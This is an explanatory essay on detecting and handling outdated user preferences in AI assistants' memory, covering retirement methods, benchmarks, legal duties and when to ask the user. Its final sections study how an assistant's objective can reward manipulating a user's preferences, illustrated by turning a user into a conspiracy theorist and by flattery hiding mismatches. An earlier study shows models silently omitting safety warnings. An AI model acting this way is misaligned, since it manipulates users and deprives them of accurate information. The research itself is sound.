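TEPA, a method published in August 2026, retires entries by counting the evidence for and against them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each entry a key, a value, a count *s* of observations that support it and a count *f* of observations that contradict it. From these they estimate the probability that the entry is still valid:

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

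TEPA revokes an entry if its *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its success rate over at least three recent observations falls below 0.34. It moves revoked entries to an archive that normal searches don't cover. TEPA considers a new value only after three supporting observations, and activates it only if its *q* is at least 0.6. An archived value can become active again in the same way, which suits preferences that come and go.

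The first rule is very slow for a well-established entry. With 20 supporting observations and *f* contradictions, *q* is 21 / (22 + *f*), which falls below 0.3 only at the 49th contradiction. The recent-success rule will therefore usually trigger first. If it uses the last three observations, two contradictions are enough, because a success rate of one in three is just under 0.34.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on a program that had to choose the right tool for a series of tasks. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks, and in one of them a different tool became the right choice without any announcement. The results for this "full reversal" phase, averaged over 50 runs, were:

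| Memory | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Append only | 0.210 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

TEPA's score amounts to two mistakes in 40 tasks, mostly just after the reversal. Last-write-wins did no better than append-only because it replaced an entry only after a new value had succeeded. The program was unlikely to find such a value while it kept following the old entry. The travel assistant has the same problem if it offers only the cheapest fare.

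The most striking result is that outdated memory was worse than no memory. Zhou and colleagues show that this happens whenever

P(stale entry retrieved) · P(stale entry followed) > benefit of the entries that are still right

If a system retrieves a stale entry 80% of the time and follows it half of those times, it loses 40 percentage points. Its other entries must offset that loss for memory to help overall, but few were still correct in the full-reversal phase. People rarely change so completely, so for most principals even append-only memory should be better overall than no memory. The risk is concentrated in the few subjects on which the person has changed.

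A second test used simulated users whose preferences reversed. After the reversal, append-only memory scored 0.138, no memory 0.837, and a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them 0.872. Over all phases, this version of TEPA and no memory were statistically indistinguishable. The user's latest feedback determined the right answer, and a system without memory had no old profile to mislead it. The test is good evidence that outdated preferences do harm, but it doesn't show that TEPA's memory of preferences helps.

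People's choices are also noisier than the results of the tool test. If the travel assistant counted each rejected proposal as a contradiction of "cheapest fare first", the rule based on *q* would never fire after the birth, because the woman still accepts 60% of proposals. The recent-success rule, applied to three proposals at a time, would fire after about six proposals on average, or three weeks. But even when she rejects only 10% of proposals, two rejections within three proposals occur about once every 63 proposals, so the assistant would wrongly revoke the entry about every seven months. Keeping revoked entries in an archive limits the damage, because the assistant can restore them.

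TEPA also received its keys from the test, so it didn't have to work out whether two observations were about the same thing. In a conversation, an assistant would have to recognise that "no more connections, please" is relevant to an entry about cheap fares. When Zhou and colleagues gave TEPA wrong keys 5% of the time, its score in the full-reversal phase fell from 0.950 to 0.908. At 20%, it fell to 0.777. Knock-on changes are even harder because the new evidence and the old entry have different keys, so TEPA would never compare the broken leg with the commute.

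When a user states each new value outright, the much simpler last-write-wins method works as well as TEPA. On a benchmark of updated facts, both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. On a version of the benchmark with a very long history, TEPA scored zero and append-only memory scored 0.350, so keeping entries up to date doesn't help if the system fails to find the relevant ones.

### Rewritten summaries and retrieved records

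Many assistants keep a written profile of the user instead of separate keyed entries. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with retrieval. The benchmark has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, change or disappear over time. An AI agent orders food, books travel and finds local services for each user over a long series of tasks, and must infer the preferences from past conversations, searches and purchases.

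In one version, a language model rewrites a summary of up to 4,096 tokens whenever new records arrive, with instructions to keep what is still valid and update what the new records contradict. In another, the system stores the raw records and retrieves up to eight passages that resemble the current task. In a third, the agent reads the full history. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, completed 50.3% of tasks with the full history, 45.4% with the summary and 43.0% with retrieval. The summary did better than retrieval in 23 of the 27 model configurations.

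Those averages include many tasks on which no preference had changed. The evidence on drift itself is a case study of one invented user over 20 tasks, in which the summary's average score was 0.18 higher. The user switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March. The summary recorded the change, but in June retrieval still returned her old orders for hotpot and spicy noodles. Retrieval also missed stable preferences that the request didn't mention. She only wanted deliveries from shops rated at least 4.3, but when she asked for a sweet soup, the agent with retrieval ordered from a shop rated 4.0.

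Despite the summary's advantage, each rewrite replaces the whole profile, as in last-write-wins, and the *PersonaMem-v3* results described earlier show how easily repeated rewriting loses facts. Opus 4.6 was also less consistent with the summary. It completed 25.9% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 29.9% with retrieval. One remedy is to let the assistant read a short summary but keep dated records behind it, so it can check or undo a rewrite.

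Correcting the recorded preferences solves only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents each user's true preferences, the two best model families completed only 51% to 53% of tasks.

### What users and developers can correct

ChatGPT used to add saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that…". Users rarely give such a cue when they only imply that something has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats to curate memories. In June 2026, it launched the current version, which also updates memories automatically. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that the earlier system "relied on users to manually manage updates" and that its memories could contradict one another.

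ChatGPT users can review, change or remove the memories they can see. A user whose diet has changed can look for the old entry, but she can't correct an inference that the memory summary leaves out.

Deleting an entry may not remove it permanently, either. If the chat it came from still exists, a background process could infer the same preference again. Marking the entry as stale is safer in this respect than deleting it, because the process can use the mark to reject the old inference.

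Anthropic's developer tools put more emphasis on the history of each entry. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that every change to a memory on the company's platform for building agents creates a permanent version. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can see which agent and session a memory came from, return to an earlier version or redact content from the history. This history is especially useful when the principal is an organisation, because one agent can write a mistake into shared memory that every other agent then reads, as ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* describes.

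A version history helps only after someone has found a mistake. An entry that nobody has touched for a year looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes an agent that reported a vendor's approval as pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it.

In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's email, photos and other Google data. At launch, Google warned that Gemini could misjudge timing and miss changes in relationships, such as a divorce. It advised users to correct Gemini in the chat, but they can do that only if they notice the mistake.

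### The legal duty to keep data accurate

In the European Union, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use the data for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

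The duty to correct also covers inferred preferences. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and its definition of profiling includes predicting personal preferences. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam candidate who wanted to see his marked script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. Under profiling guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the right to correction covers both the data used to build a profile and the profile itself.

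It is less clear when an inferred preference counts as inaccurate. The court in *Nowak* tied accuracy to purpose, so a wrong answer in an exam script is accurate data because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day. By the same reasoning, "preferred the cheapest fare in 2025" remains accurate as history after the birth, but an assistant that uses it to choose flights in 2026 is treating it as current. In an example from the guidelines, a computer system places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. That profile isn't necessarily wrong if he never becomes ill, since it gives only a probability. An assistant could similarly defend an entry that the new mother "probably" wants direct flights, but the same guess would be harder to defend if recorded as a fact.

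The GDPR also has a rough equivalent of the "unknown" mark. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of her data can require the company to restrict its use while it checks. This right, like the right to correction, depends on the person knowing about the entry. The Article 5 duty to keep data accurate doesn't depend on a complaint, but the regulation doesn't specify how often a company must look for changes that nobody has reported, or whether "every reasonable step" includes running a change detector.

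Keeping old entries for audit can conflict with the law. The GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data in identifiable form, and gives special protection to data about religious belief and health. If a man has left his church, an archived entry about his former faith helps an assistant avoid inferring it again. But the entry is still sensitive data about him, and he may want it erased.

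## Asking the principal, and acting before the answer comes

An entry marked "unknown" stays that way until more evidence arrives, and the quickest way to get evidence is usually to ask. But every question takes some of the principal's time. A simple rule is to ask when

P(entry is stale) · loss from acting on it > cost of the question

Suppose an unwanted connection would leave the new mother £40 worse off, even after the cheaper fare, and answering a question takes attention she values at £2. Asking is worthwhile when the probability that "cheapest fare first" is outdated exceeds 5%. Before the assistant hears about the baby, that probability is 1%, so it should book without asking. After she mentions the birth, the probability is about 7.6%, so a question is worthwhile even before she has rejected a flight.

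If the assistant only proposes flights, a bad proposal wastes a few seconds of her time, which is too little to justify a question. But the same entry will spoil later proposals too, so the loss should include all the trouble it would cause before the assistant noticed the change some other way. With the detectors described earlier, that could take five weeks or more.

Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for the benefit of asking a question. It is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate this value and ask only when it exceeded the burden of asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, because a fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the difference in stakes.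 Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The simple rule covers only the case where the assistant would follow the old entry if it didn't ask. Once a change is very likely, the assistant would do better to follow the new preference, and asking then guards against acting on a change that hasn't happened. If booking a direct flight would cost her £50 when she still wants the cheapest, asking is worthwhile while the probability of a change is between 5% and 96%.

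The rule also assumes that her answer is correct and comes in time. Neither is certain.

### How often to run a routine check

An assistant can also check entries that it has no particular reason to doubt. Let *h* be the hazard rate per week, *L* the loss for each week that the entry is stale, *c* the cost of a question and *T* the number of weeks between checks. The questions cost *c*/*T* per week. The probability of a change between two checks is about *hT*, and on average the change comes halfway through, which leaves the entry stale for *T*/2 weeks. The expected loss is therefore *hT* · *LT*/2 per interval, or *hLT*/2 per week, and

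total cost per week = *c*/*T* + *hLT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when *c*/*T*² = *hL*/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*hL*))

With *h* = 0.01, *L* = 2 and *c* = 1, the best interval is √100, or 10 weeks. The total loss is 0.20 per week, half from questions and half from staleness. Checking every 5 weeks or every 20 would raise it only to 0.25. This tolerance is useful because estimates of the hazard rate are rough. An assistant that overestimates the rate fourfold will check twice as often as it should, which raises the total loss by 25%.

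The interval shrinks with the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times as large shortens it only tenfold, from ten weeks to one. The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily, which is often untrue when the stakes are high. Standing authority to sell someone's shares may do no harm for years and then a great deal in one afternoon. The assistant should check such an entry just before using it. If it uses an entry twice a year and the hazard rate is 1% a week, there is a 23% chance that the preference has changed since the last use. Asking is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake would be more than 4.3 times the burden of the question.

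At the other extreme, some entries aren't worth checking. If *c* is greater than *L*/*h*, asking is worse than serving the old preference for as long as such preferences typically last. A favourite font may be one of these entries.

Checking each of fifty entries every ten weeks would mean five questions a week, which few people would tolerate. The assistant could instead send one summary of all fifty. If reading it takes as much effort as answering ten questions, the best interval is about four and a half weeks, and the total burden is less than half that of separate checks. This works only if she reads the summary.

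### Scheduled and event-triggered reviews

US stockbrokers must send their customers a summary of this kind. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms to record each individual customer's income, net worth, job and investment objectives, among other details. The firm must send the customer a copy within 30 days of opening the account and then at least every 36 months, with a prominent request to mark any corrections. The customer doesn't have to reply, and if they don't, the old record stays in place. The firm must keep sending copies only if, in the past 36 months, it has had to judge whether an investment suited that customer.

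At a hazard rate of 2% a month, 52% of the entries in a record of preferences would change in the 36 months between letters, although investment objectives may well last longer than tastes in flights. The rule therefore adds reviews triggered by events. When a firm learns that a customer's objectives have changed, it must send her the updated record within 30 days. When it learns of a new address, it must send a notice to the old one, which gives her a chance to find out if a stranger made the change.

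Advice on end-of-life care plans ties reviews even more closely to events. Harvard Health's *Keep your health care directives up to date* lists the "five d's", the American Bar Association's suggested times for reviewing one's wishes: a new decade of life, a death, a divorce, a diagnosis and a decline in health. Only the new decade comes on a schedule. Mayo Clinic's *Reviewing and changing advance directives* recommends a review after a new diagnosis or a change in marital status, and otherwise about every ten years. With the ten-year schedule alone, someone who learned in the second year that she had cancer would not review her plan for about another eight years.

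Scheduled checks are still necessary for changes that happen without a visible event, but they can be less frequent. Suppose three-quarters of changes follow events that the assistant hears about, and it checks with the principal after each event. The hazard rate for the remaining changes is a quarter of the original, so the ten-week interval becomes 20 weeks.

### Choosing between acting and asking

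*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether language models adjust to how certain a preference is. It calls a preference *established* if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, *uncertain* if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has superseded it. The researchers first asked people which reply they preferred in each of 500 dialogues in five languages, with three people judging each dialogue.

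| What the preferred reply did | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asked an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checked whether the preference still held | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offered options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledged a change and updated | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People rarely wanted the assistant to ask about a settled preference or rely on a doubtful one. In both doubtful states, offering options was nearly as popular as asking.

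To test models, Dey and colleagues generated conversations for 250 invented users, each with a life story spanning 10 to 14 sessions. About 90% of the stories contained planted changes, such as a move from three-star to four-star hotels. In one conversation, a user who normally books three-star hotels says of a reunion weekend that "we might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." A good reply asks whether to stay with three stars.

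When eight models wrote their own replies, they used a suitable strategy 83% of the time for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62% on uncertain preferences and 68% on revised ones. The models mostly acted on the old preference. They had difficulty choosing to ask or hedge without being told to, but they could recognise a suitable reply among four candidates 82% to 90% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When told which strategy to use, they followed it on 95% of turns.

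Prompting didn't solve this. Worked examples improved replies about revised preferences by 4.7% but worsened replies about established ones by 3.4%, so they mainly made the models more cautious overall. Telling a model which preferences were established, uncertain or revised had almost no effect. A memory system that marks an entry as "unknown" may therefore achieve little if it only adds the mark to the prompt.

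Training helped more. Dey and colleagues inferred from a model's internal activity which strategy it was about to use, and rewarded it for matching what people preferred in that state. In four smaller models, this raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to 65.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 55.5%.

The failure rates depend partly on the scoring, which counts only a reply's main strategy. Many replies acted on the old preference and also asked a question or offered options, which may be reasonable. Giving credit for any suitable element raises the scores to 49% for uncertain preferences and 57% for revised ones. The story plan determines when a preference has changed, so some turns may count as "revised" when the user has barely hinted at the change.

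### What a question costs

Questions differ in how much attention they take. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit for each question, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model rates how hard to read and how avoidable each question is. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, their judgments matched this measure 75% of the time.

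In simulated customer service, agents with no limit on questions asked 2.84 per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. So the first few questions provided most of the benefit. Agents demanded slightly less attention, with little loss of score, when they checked a record of the user's earlier answers and dropped questions she had already answered.

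That check would be risky over months. The agents' record covered a single session, in which an earlier answer was still likely to be right. An assistant that used the check for a year would not ask the new mother whether she still wants the cheapest fare, because she has "already answered", even though asking again could reveal that the entry is stale. The check needs to account for how old the answer is and what has happened since.

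The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments from 2004 and 2008 showing that an interruption's effect on people's work depends on when it comes, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question about connections disrupts her less while she is booking a trip than in the middle of a meeting.

A less obvious drawback of asking questions is that people then check the assistant's work less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of each person's three tasks, the assistant's recommendation broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and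 accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For instance, someone who has just told the assistant whether she would fit a smart lock herself may overlook that the installation date is too late. Zheng and colleagues tailored the recommendations to people's answers, so the effect may come partly from the tailoring. Either way, an assistant that asks about one entry shouldn't count on the principal to spot errors in the others.

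### Answers that merely confirm the old entry

The most natural way to check an entry is to repeat it and ask whether it still holds, but people sometimes confirm things that aren't true. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) examines a data error in a German household survey. Interviewers mistakenly told some people that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the time of the previous interview, and asked how long it had continued. Official records showed that the reminder was false for 280 households, and in 64.3% of them, the person did not correct it.

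Difficulty remembering predicted who would do this, but lack of interest in the survey didn't. The figure was 80.4% when the benefit had ended one to three months before the previous interview and 48.2% when it had ended 14 months or more before. People with several periods on the benefit were also more likely to accept the false reminder.

If an assistant's questions worked this badly, they would reveal a stale entry only 36% of the time, so the probability of staleness needed to justify a £2 question would rise from 5% to 14%. A "yes" would also be weak evidence that the entry is current, lowering a 25% probability of staleness only to 18%. If the assistant then recorded the entry as freshly confirmed, it would postpone the next check.

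The survey question was unusually leading, though, because it assumed people received the benefit unless they objected. Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, compared several wordings in surveys and checked some of the answers against official records. They found no sign that people said "yes" just to save effort, and they recommend reminding people of their previous answer and asking "Is that still the case?" Without a reminder, people more often failed to report that something had continued. But no wording captured real changes well. When people had newly entered a type of job or started receiving a benefit, the most common pattern of answers in every version implied that nothing had changed.

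These studies concern facts about work and income, which people can in principle look up. Preferences may be more sensitive to wording, because people sometimes construct them on the spot. Showing her both flights also avoids suggesting an answer: "There's a flight for £140 with a change in Frankfurt and a direct one for £200. Which would you like?"

### Acting before the answer comes

Sometimes a cheap fare expires in an hour and the principal is asleep. The assistant then has to choose without knowing which version of her preferences is right, and an option that is acceptable under both may be better than the best option under either. Suppose three flights are available, with the following losses compared with her ideal choice:

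| Flight | Loss if she still wants the cheapest | Loss if she now wants direct flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, with a connection | £0 | £40 |
| Direct, £60 more | £50 | £0 |
| Direct at 6 a.m., £15 more | £15 | £10 |

The early flight isn't ideal in either case, but it has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a change is between 33% and 78%. After two rejections, the probability is 57%, and the early flight has an expected loss of about £12, compared with £23 for the connection and £21 or £22 for the more expensive direct flight. Asking is still better if she can answer in time, since a question costs only £2.

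The assistant can also prefer steps it can undo, such as reserving a seat or buying a ticket with free cancellation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that accounts for possible later corrections when deciding whether to ask. It considers several things the user might want, simulates her answer to a question or her correction after an action, and compares the expected results. On household tasks where it couldn't rely on later corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, while an assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On a question-answering task where users could easily correct it, it often concluded that asking first had no advantage.

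Those users were simulations that compared the result with a known aim. A real principal may not notice the problem, so the benefit of acting first depends on the chance that she does. If she notices with probability *q* and a correction costs *k*, the expected loss from following a stale entry is

(1 − *q*) · *L* + *q* · *k*

where *L* is now the loss from a single uncorrected booking. With a £40 loss, a £3 correction and a 90% chance that she notices, this is £6.70. At a 25% probability of staleness, the expected loss from booking is £1.68, slightly less than the £2 question, so the assistant should book. If she would notice only half the time, the figure rises to £5.38 and it should ask first.

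The principal can notice a mistake more easily if the assistant states the assumption it acted on. "Booked the £140 flight with a change in Frankfurt, since you usually choose the cheapest. You can cancel free until 6 p.m. tomorrow" shows her the old entry, how it affected the booking and how long she has to cancel, which a confirmation number alone would not. If she doesn't reply, the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as confirmation of the entry, since she may not have read the message.

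### Permissions that lapse and prohibitions that persist

Acting on an outdated permission is often much more harmful than obeying an outdated prohibition. Suppose a man told his assistant never to book a flight before 8 a.m. and no longer minds early starts. If the assistant keeps obeying, he misses some cheap fares. Now suppose he allowed it to spend up to £500 without asking while he was renovating his house. If it keeps using that permission after he has run short of money, it could do real damage. A sensible default is therefore to let permissions lapse unless the principal renews them, and to keep prohibitions until he lifts them. If a permission lapses too early, the assistant usually just has to ask one extra question.

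The asking rule can set the expiry date. If an unwanted purchase would cost him £50 and a question costs £2, asking becomes worthwhile once the probability of staleness reaches 4%. At a hazard rate of 1% a week, that happens about four weeks after his last confirmation. Some permissions should also end when a particular event occurs. In many US states, a divorce automatically ends a spouse's authority to make medical decisions under an advance directive, according to Harvard Health. US brokers must keep a dated signature from every customer who lets them trade at their own discretion. The record-keeping rule sets no expiry for that authority, but the date shows how old it is.

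The default fails when a restriction stops the assistant from preventing harm. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, such as where to set up a generator at a house with an attached garage. In the basic version, 4% to 16% of answers, depending on the model, left out at least one critical point. When the assistant's memory also recorded that the user "prefers short, simple answers", 12% to 64% did. Of these incomplete answers, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything was missing.

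Someone may have asked for short answers during one busy week without thinking about carbon monoxide. Following that request until she withdraws it would be dangerous, because she can't tell that a warning is being left out. The same harm could happen while she still wants short answers, since she probably never meant to exclude safety warnings. But short answers can still be safe. One model's 23-word reply kept a warning about distance from the house.

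Disclosure only partly solves the problem. In a harder version, the user was also anxious and asked the assistant to keep it simple. Cahyono instructed the models never to leave out critical information and to mention any details they omitted. Unannounced gaps fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but the share of answers missing something critical fell only from 68% to 58% for the worst model, and not at all for another. Having the model list what the user must know before considering her style preferences worked better for four of the five models.

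Letting permissions lapse can also do harm, for instance if the assistant stops reordering a diabetic's insulin. It is better to compare the harm of following an outdated entry with the harm of dropping a valid one.

| Entry | Harm from following it when stale | Harm from dropping it when valid | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights before 8 a.m. | Missed bargains | An unwanted early start | Keep until lifted |
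| May spend £500 without asking | Unaffordable purchases | An extra question | Let it lapse |
| Keep answers short | A missing safety warning | A longer answer than she wanted | Keep, but never for critical points |
| May reorder insulin every month | A surplus box | No insulin | Keep, and ask in advance whether to continue |

The assistant should also ask occasionally whether a prohibition still applies, or small inconveniences from outdated ones will accumulate for years. It can keep following the prohibition while it waits for an answer.

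### When the person with authority changes

In an organisation, the principal can stay the same while the person who speaks for it changes. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant has recorded that Maria, the head of finance, can approve orders of up to £10,000. In March she moves to the sales department, and in April she tells the assistant to go ahead with an £8,000 order. The message is genuine and her views on suppliers haven't changed, so a detector that monitors her choices won't reveal that the assistant's record of her authority is out of date.

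Maria may not know exactly when her authority ended, or may want the order for her new department, so asking her isn't a reliable check. The assistant should consult the company's current list of approvers or someone who has the power to appoint them. If it can look this up automatically, the check takes almost no effort, and the assistant should do it before every large order instead of on a schedule. US brokers must similarly keep a current record of who may trade on a company's margin account (one that allows borrowing). The 36-month letters go only to individual customers.

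Requests to change the list need care too, because an impostor could claim to be the new head of finance. Just as the brokers write to the old address, the assistant can notify both Maria and the person who appointed her successor. It can also hold large orders until the appointment is confirmed.

Only some entries carry over to Maria's successor. A ban on a supplier may be company policy, and by the default above it stays in force until someone with authority lifts it. Maria's permission to pay invoices without a second signature should lapse when she leaves the post. Her preference for one-page reports was personal, and the new head of finance may want ten pages. The assistant can tell these apart only if it recorded who supplied each entry and whether that person was stating a company rule or a personal preference. Without that record, every entry it learned from Maria becomes doubtful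 when she leaves.

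## When the assistant itself caused the change

Suppose the travel assistant has no change detector and keeps proposing the cheapest fare after the birth. The new mother rejects 40% of its proposals for months, and then her rejection rate gradually falls back to 10%. A detector installed at that point will find nothing wrong, because the assistant's model predicts her choices as well as it did before the birth. She may have stopped minding connections now that the child is older, or she may have adapted to the assistant, either by getting used to connections or by giving up hope of anything better.

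*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A woman who half-heartedly accepts thirty connecting flights may end up not minding them. This differs from selective feedback, where the assistant sees too few of her reactions, because here her reactions themselves have changed.

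*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a change in the data *exogenous* if it comes from outside the deployed model and *endogenous* if the model's own outputs cause it. Most definitions of concept drift don't make this distinction, as Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*.

### How the loop hides an outdated model

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe the feedback loop with two equations. *V* stands for what a person values, *M* for the assistant's model of it, and *E* for the values that would suit her present circumstances:

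change in *V* per step = α · (*M* − *V*) + *w* · (*E* − *V*)

change in *M* per step = λ · (*V* − *M*)

The assistant pulls her towards its model of her with strength α, her own experience pulls her towards *E* with strength *w*, and the assistant updates its model at rate λ. Suppose *E* moves a distance *v* at every step. Eventually *V* and *M* follow at the same speed, with constant gaps between them. For *M* to move at speed *v*, λ · (*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the gap between the person and the model is *v*/λ. Substituting this into the first equation gives her own lag behind her circumstances:

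*E* − *V* = *v* · (α + λ) / (λ · *w*)

The assistant's influence, α, increases her lag but has no effect on the gap between her and the model. With the default values from the simulations (λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002), the formulas give:

| Assistant's influence (α) | Person's lag behind her circumstances | Gap between person and model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
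| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

A detector based on prediction error measures only the last column. In the bottom row, the person is six times as far behind as she would be without the assistant's influence, but the detector detects nothing. The simulated people also use an assistant more when it matches them closely, so a person keeps using an assistant that has fallen behind with her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes it harder to escape because it hides any remaining mismatch.

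The equations assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, so they can't show how strong the pull is in practice. They also assume that some set of values suits a person's circumstances best, which is doubtful for something like religion. But they do suggest that updating the assistant's model faster would help. If the assistant in the bottom row updated its model five times as fast, the person's lag would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, because the assistant would be pulling her towards more recent values.

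Experiments with standard detectors found the same blind spot. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested them on generated data in which a system's own predictions made some kinds of case more common. The Drift Detection Method, which signals drift when errors increase, failed in every scenario because the feedback reduced errors. ADWIN reliably detected all but the weakest feedback, but it can't distinguish drift caused by the system from drift caused by something outside it.

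### A reward function that the assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an assistant should aim for when it can change what a person wants. It starts from the Markov Decision Process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and moves to a new state *s*′ with some probability. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the system tries to maximise its total score over a planning horizon of *H* steps.

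A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything that affects how she would judge a step, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. It has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
- *A*, the actions available to the system
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that an action leads to a given new state of the world and a given new cognitive state
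- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores a step at 10 if the system does nothing and at −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same two actions at −100 and 100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he reverts to his original state. The totals over ten steps depend on which Bob does the scoring:

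| | Bob as he is at each step | The original Bob | Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show him conspiracy theories | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show them | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If developers assume that Bob's preferences are fixed and train the system to maximise the satisfaction he reports at each step, the system will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although they never asked for that. Doing so loses 100 on the first step but gains 100 on each of the other nine. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective of this kind.

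The planning horizon matters because influence often lowers the score at first. Showing Bob conspiracy theories for *H* steps scores 100*H* − 200, against 10*H* for doing nothing, so influence scores higher over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. Influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the system can reach a higher average score after changing the person than it can without changing them.

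A short planning horizon isn't safe either. Clickbait attracts the next click but reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it but might not if it planned further ahead. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to benefit the system's objective, but it also takes their delayed downsides into account.

### Eight notions of alignment

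The example leaves open which Bob should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Notion | Who judges each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards manipulation even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in old preferences |
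| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would probably have become without the system | Forgoes improvements on that course, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at that step, but the system must leave the natural course of her preferences unchanged | Rules out helpful influence and often any action |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
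| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A plan qualifies only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the qualifying plans, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

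Training on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them. Initial reward can also go wrong, as another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant serving that ambition talks him into becoming a poet and keeps encouraging him long after he has come to hate the life.

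Perfect change detection would move an assistant from one flawed objective to another. An assistant that never updates its model of its principal serves the preferences the principal had at the start, while one that follows every change at once comes close to serving whatever the principal prefers at the moment.

No formula based on the scores alone can fix this. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is on the sofa with her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After a nudge, she feels energetic and wants the nudges to continue, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. To treat the two cases differently, a system needs information that isn't in the scores, such as how the change came about.

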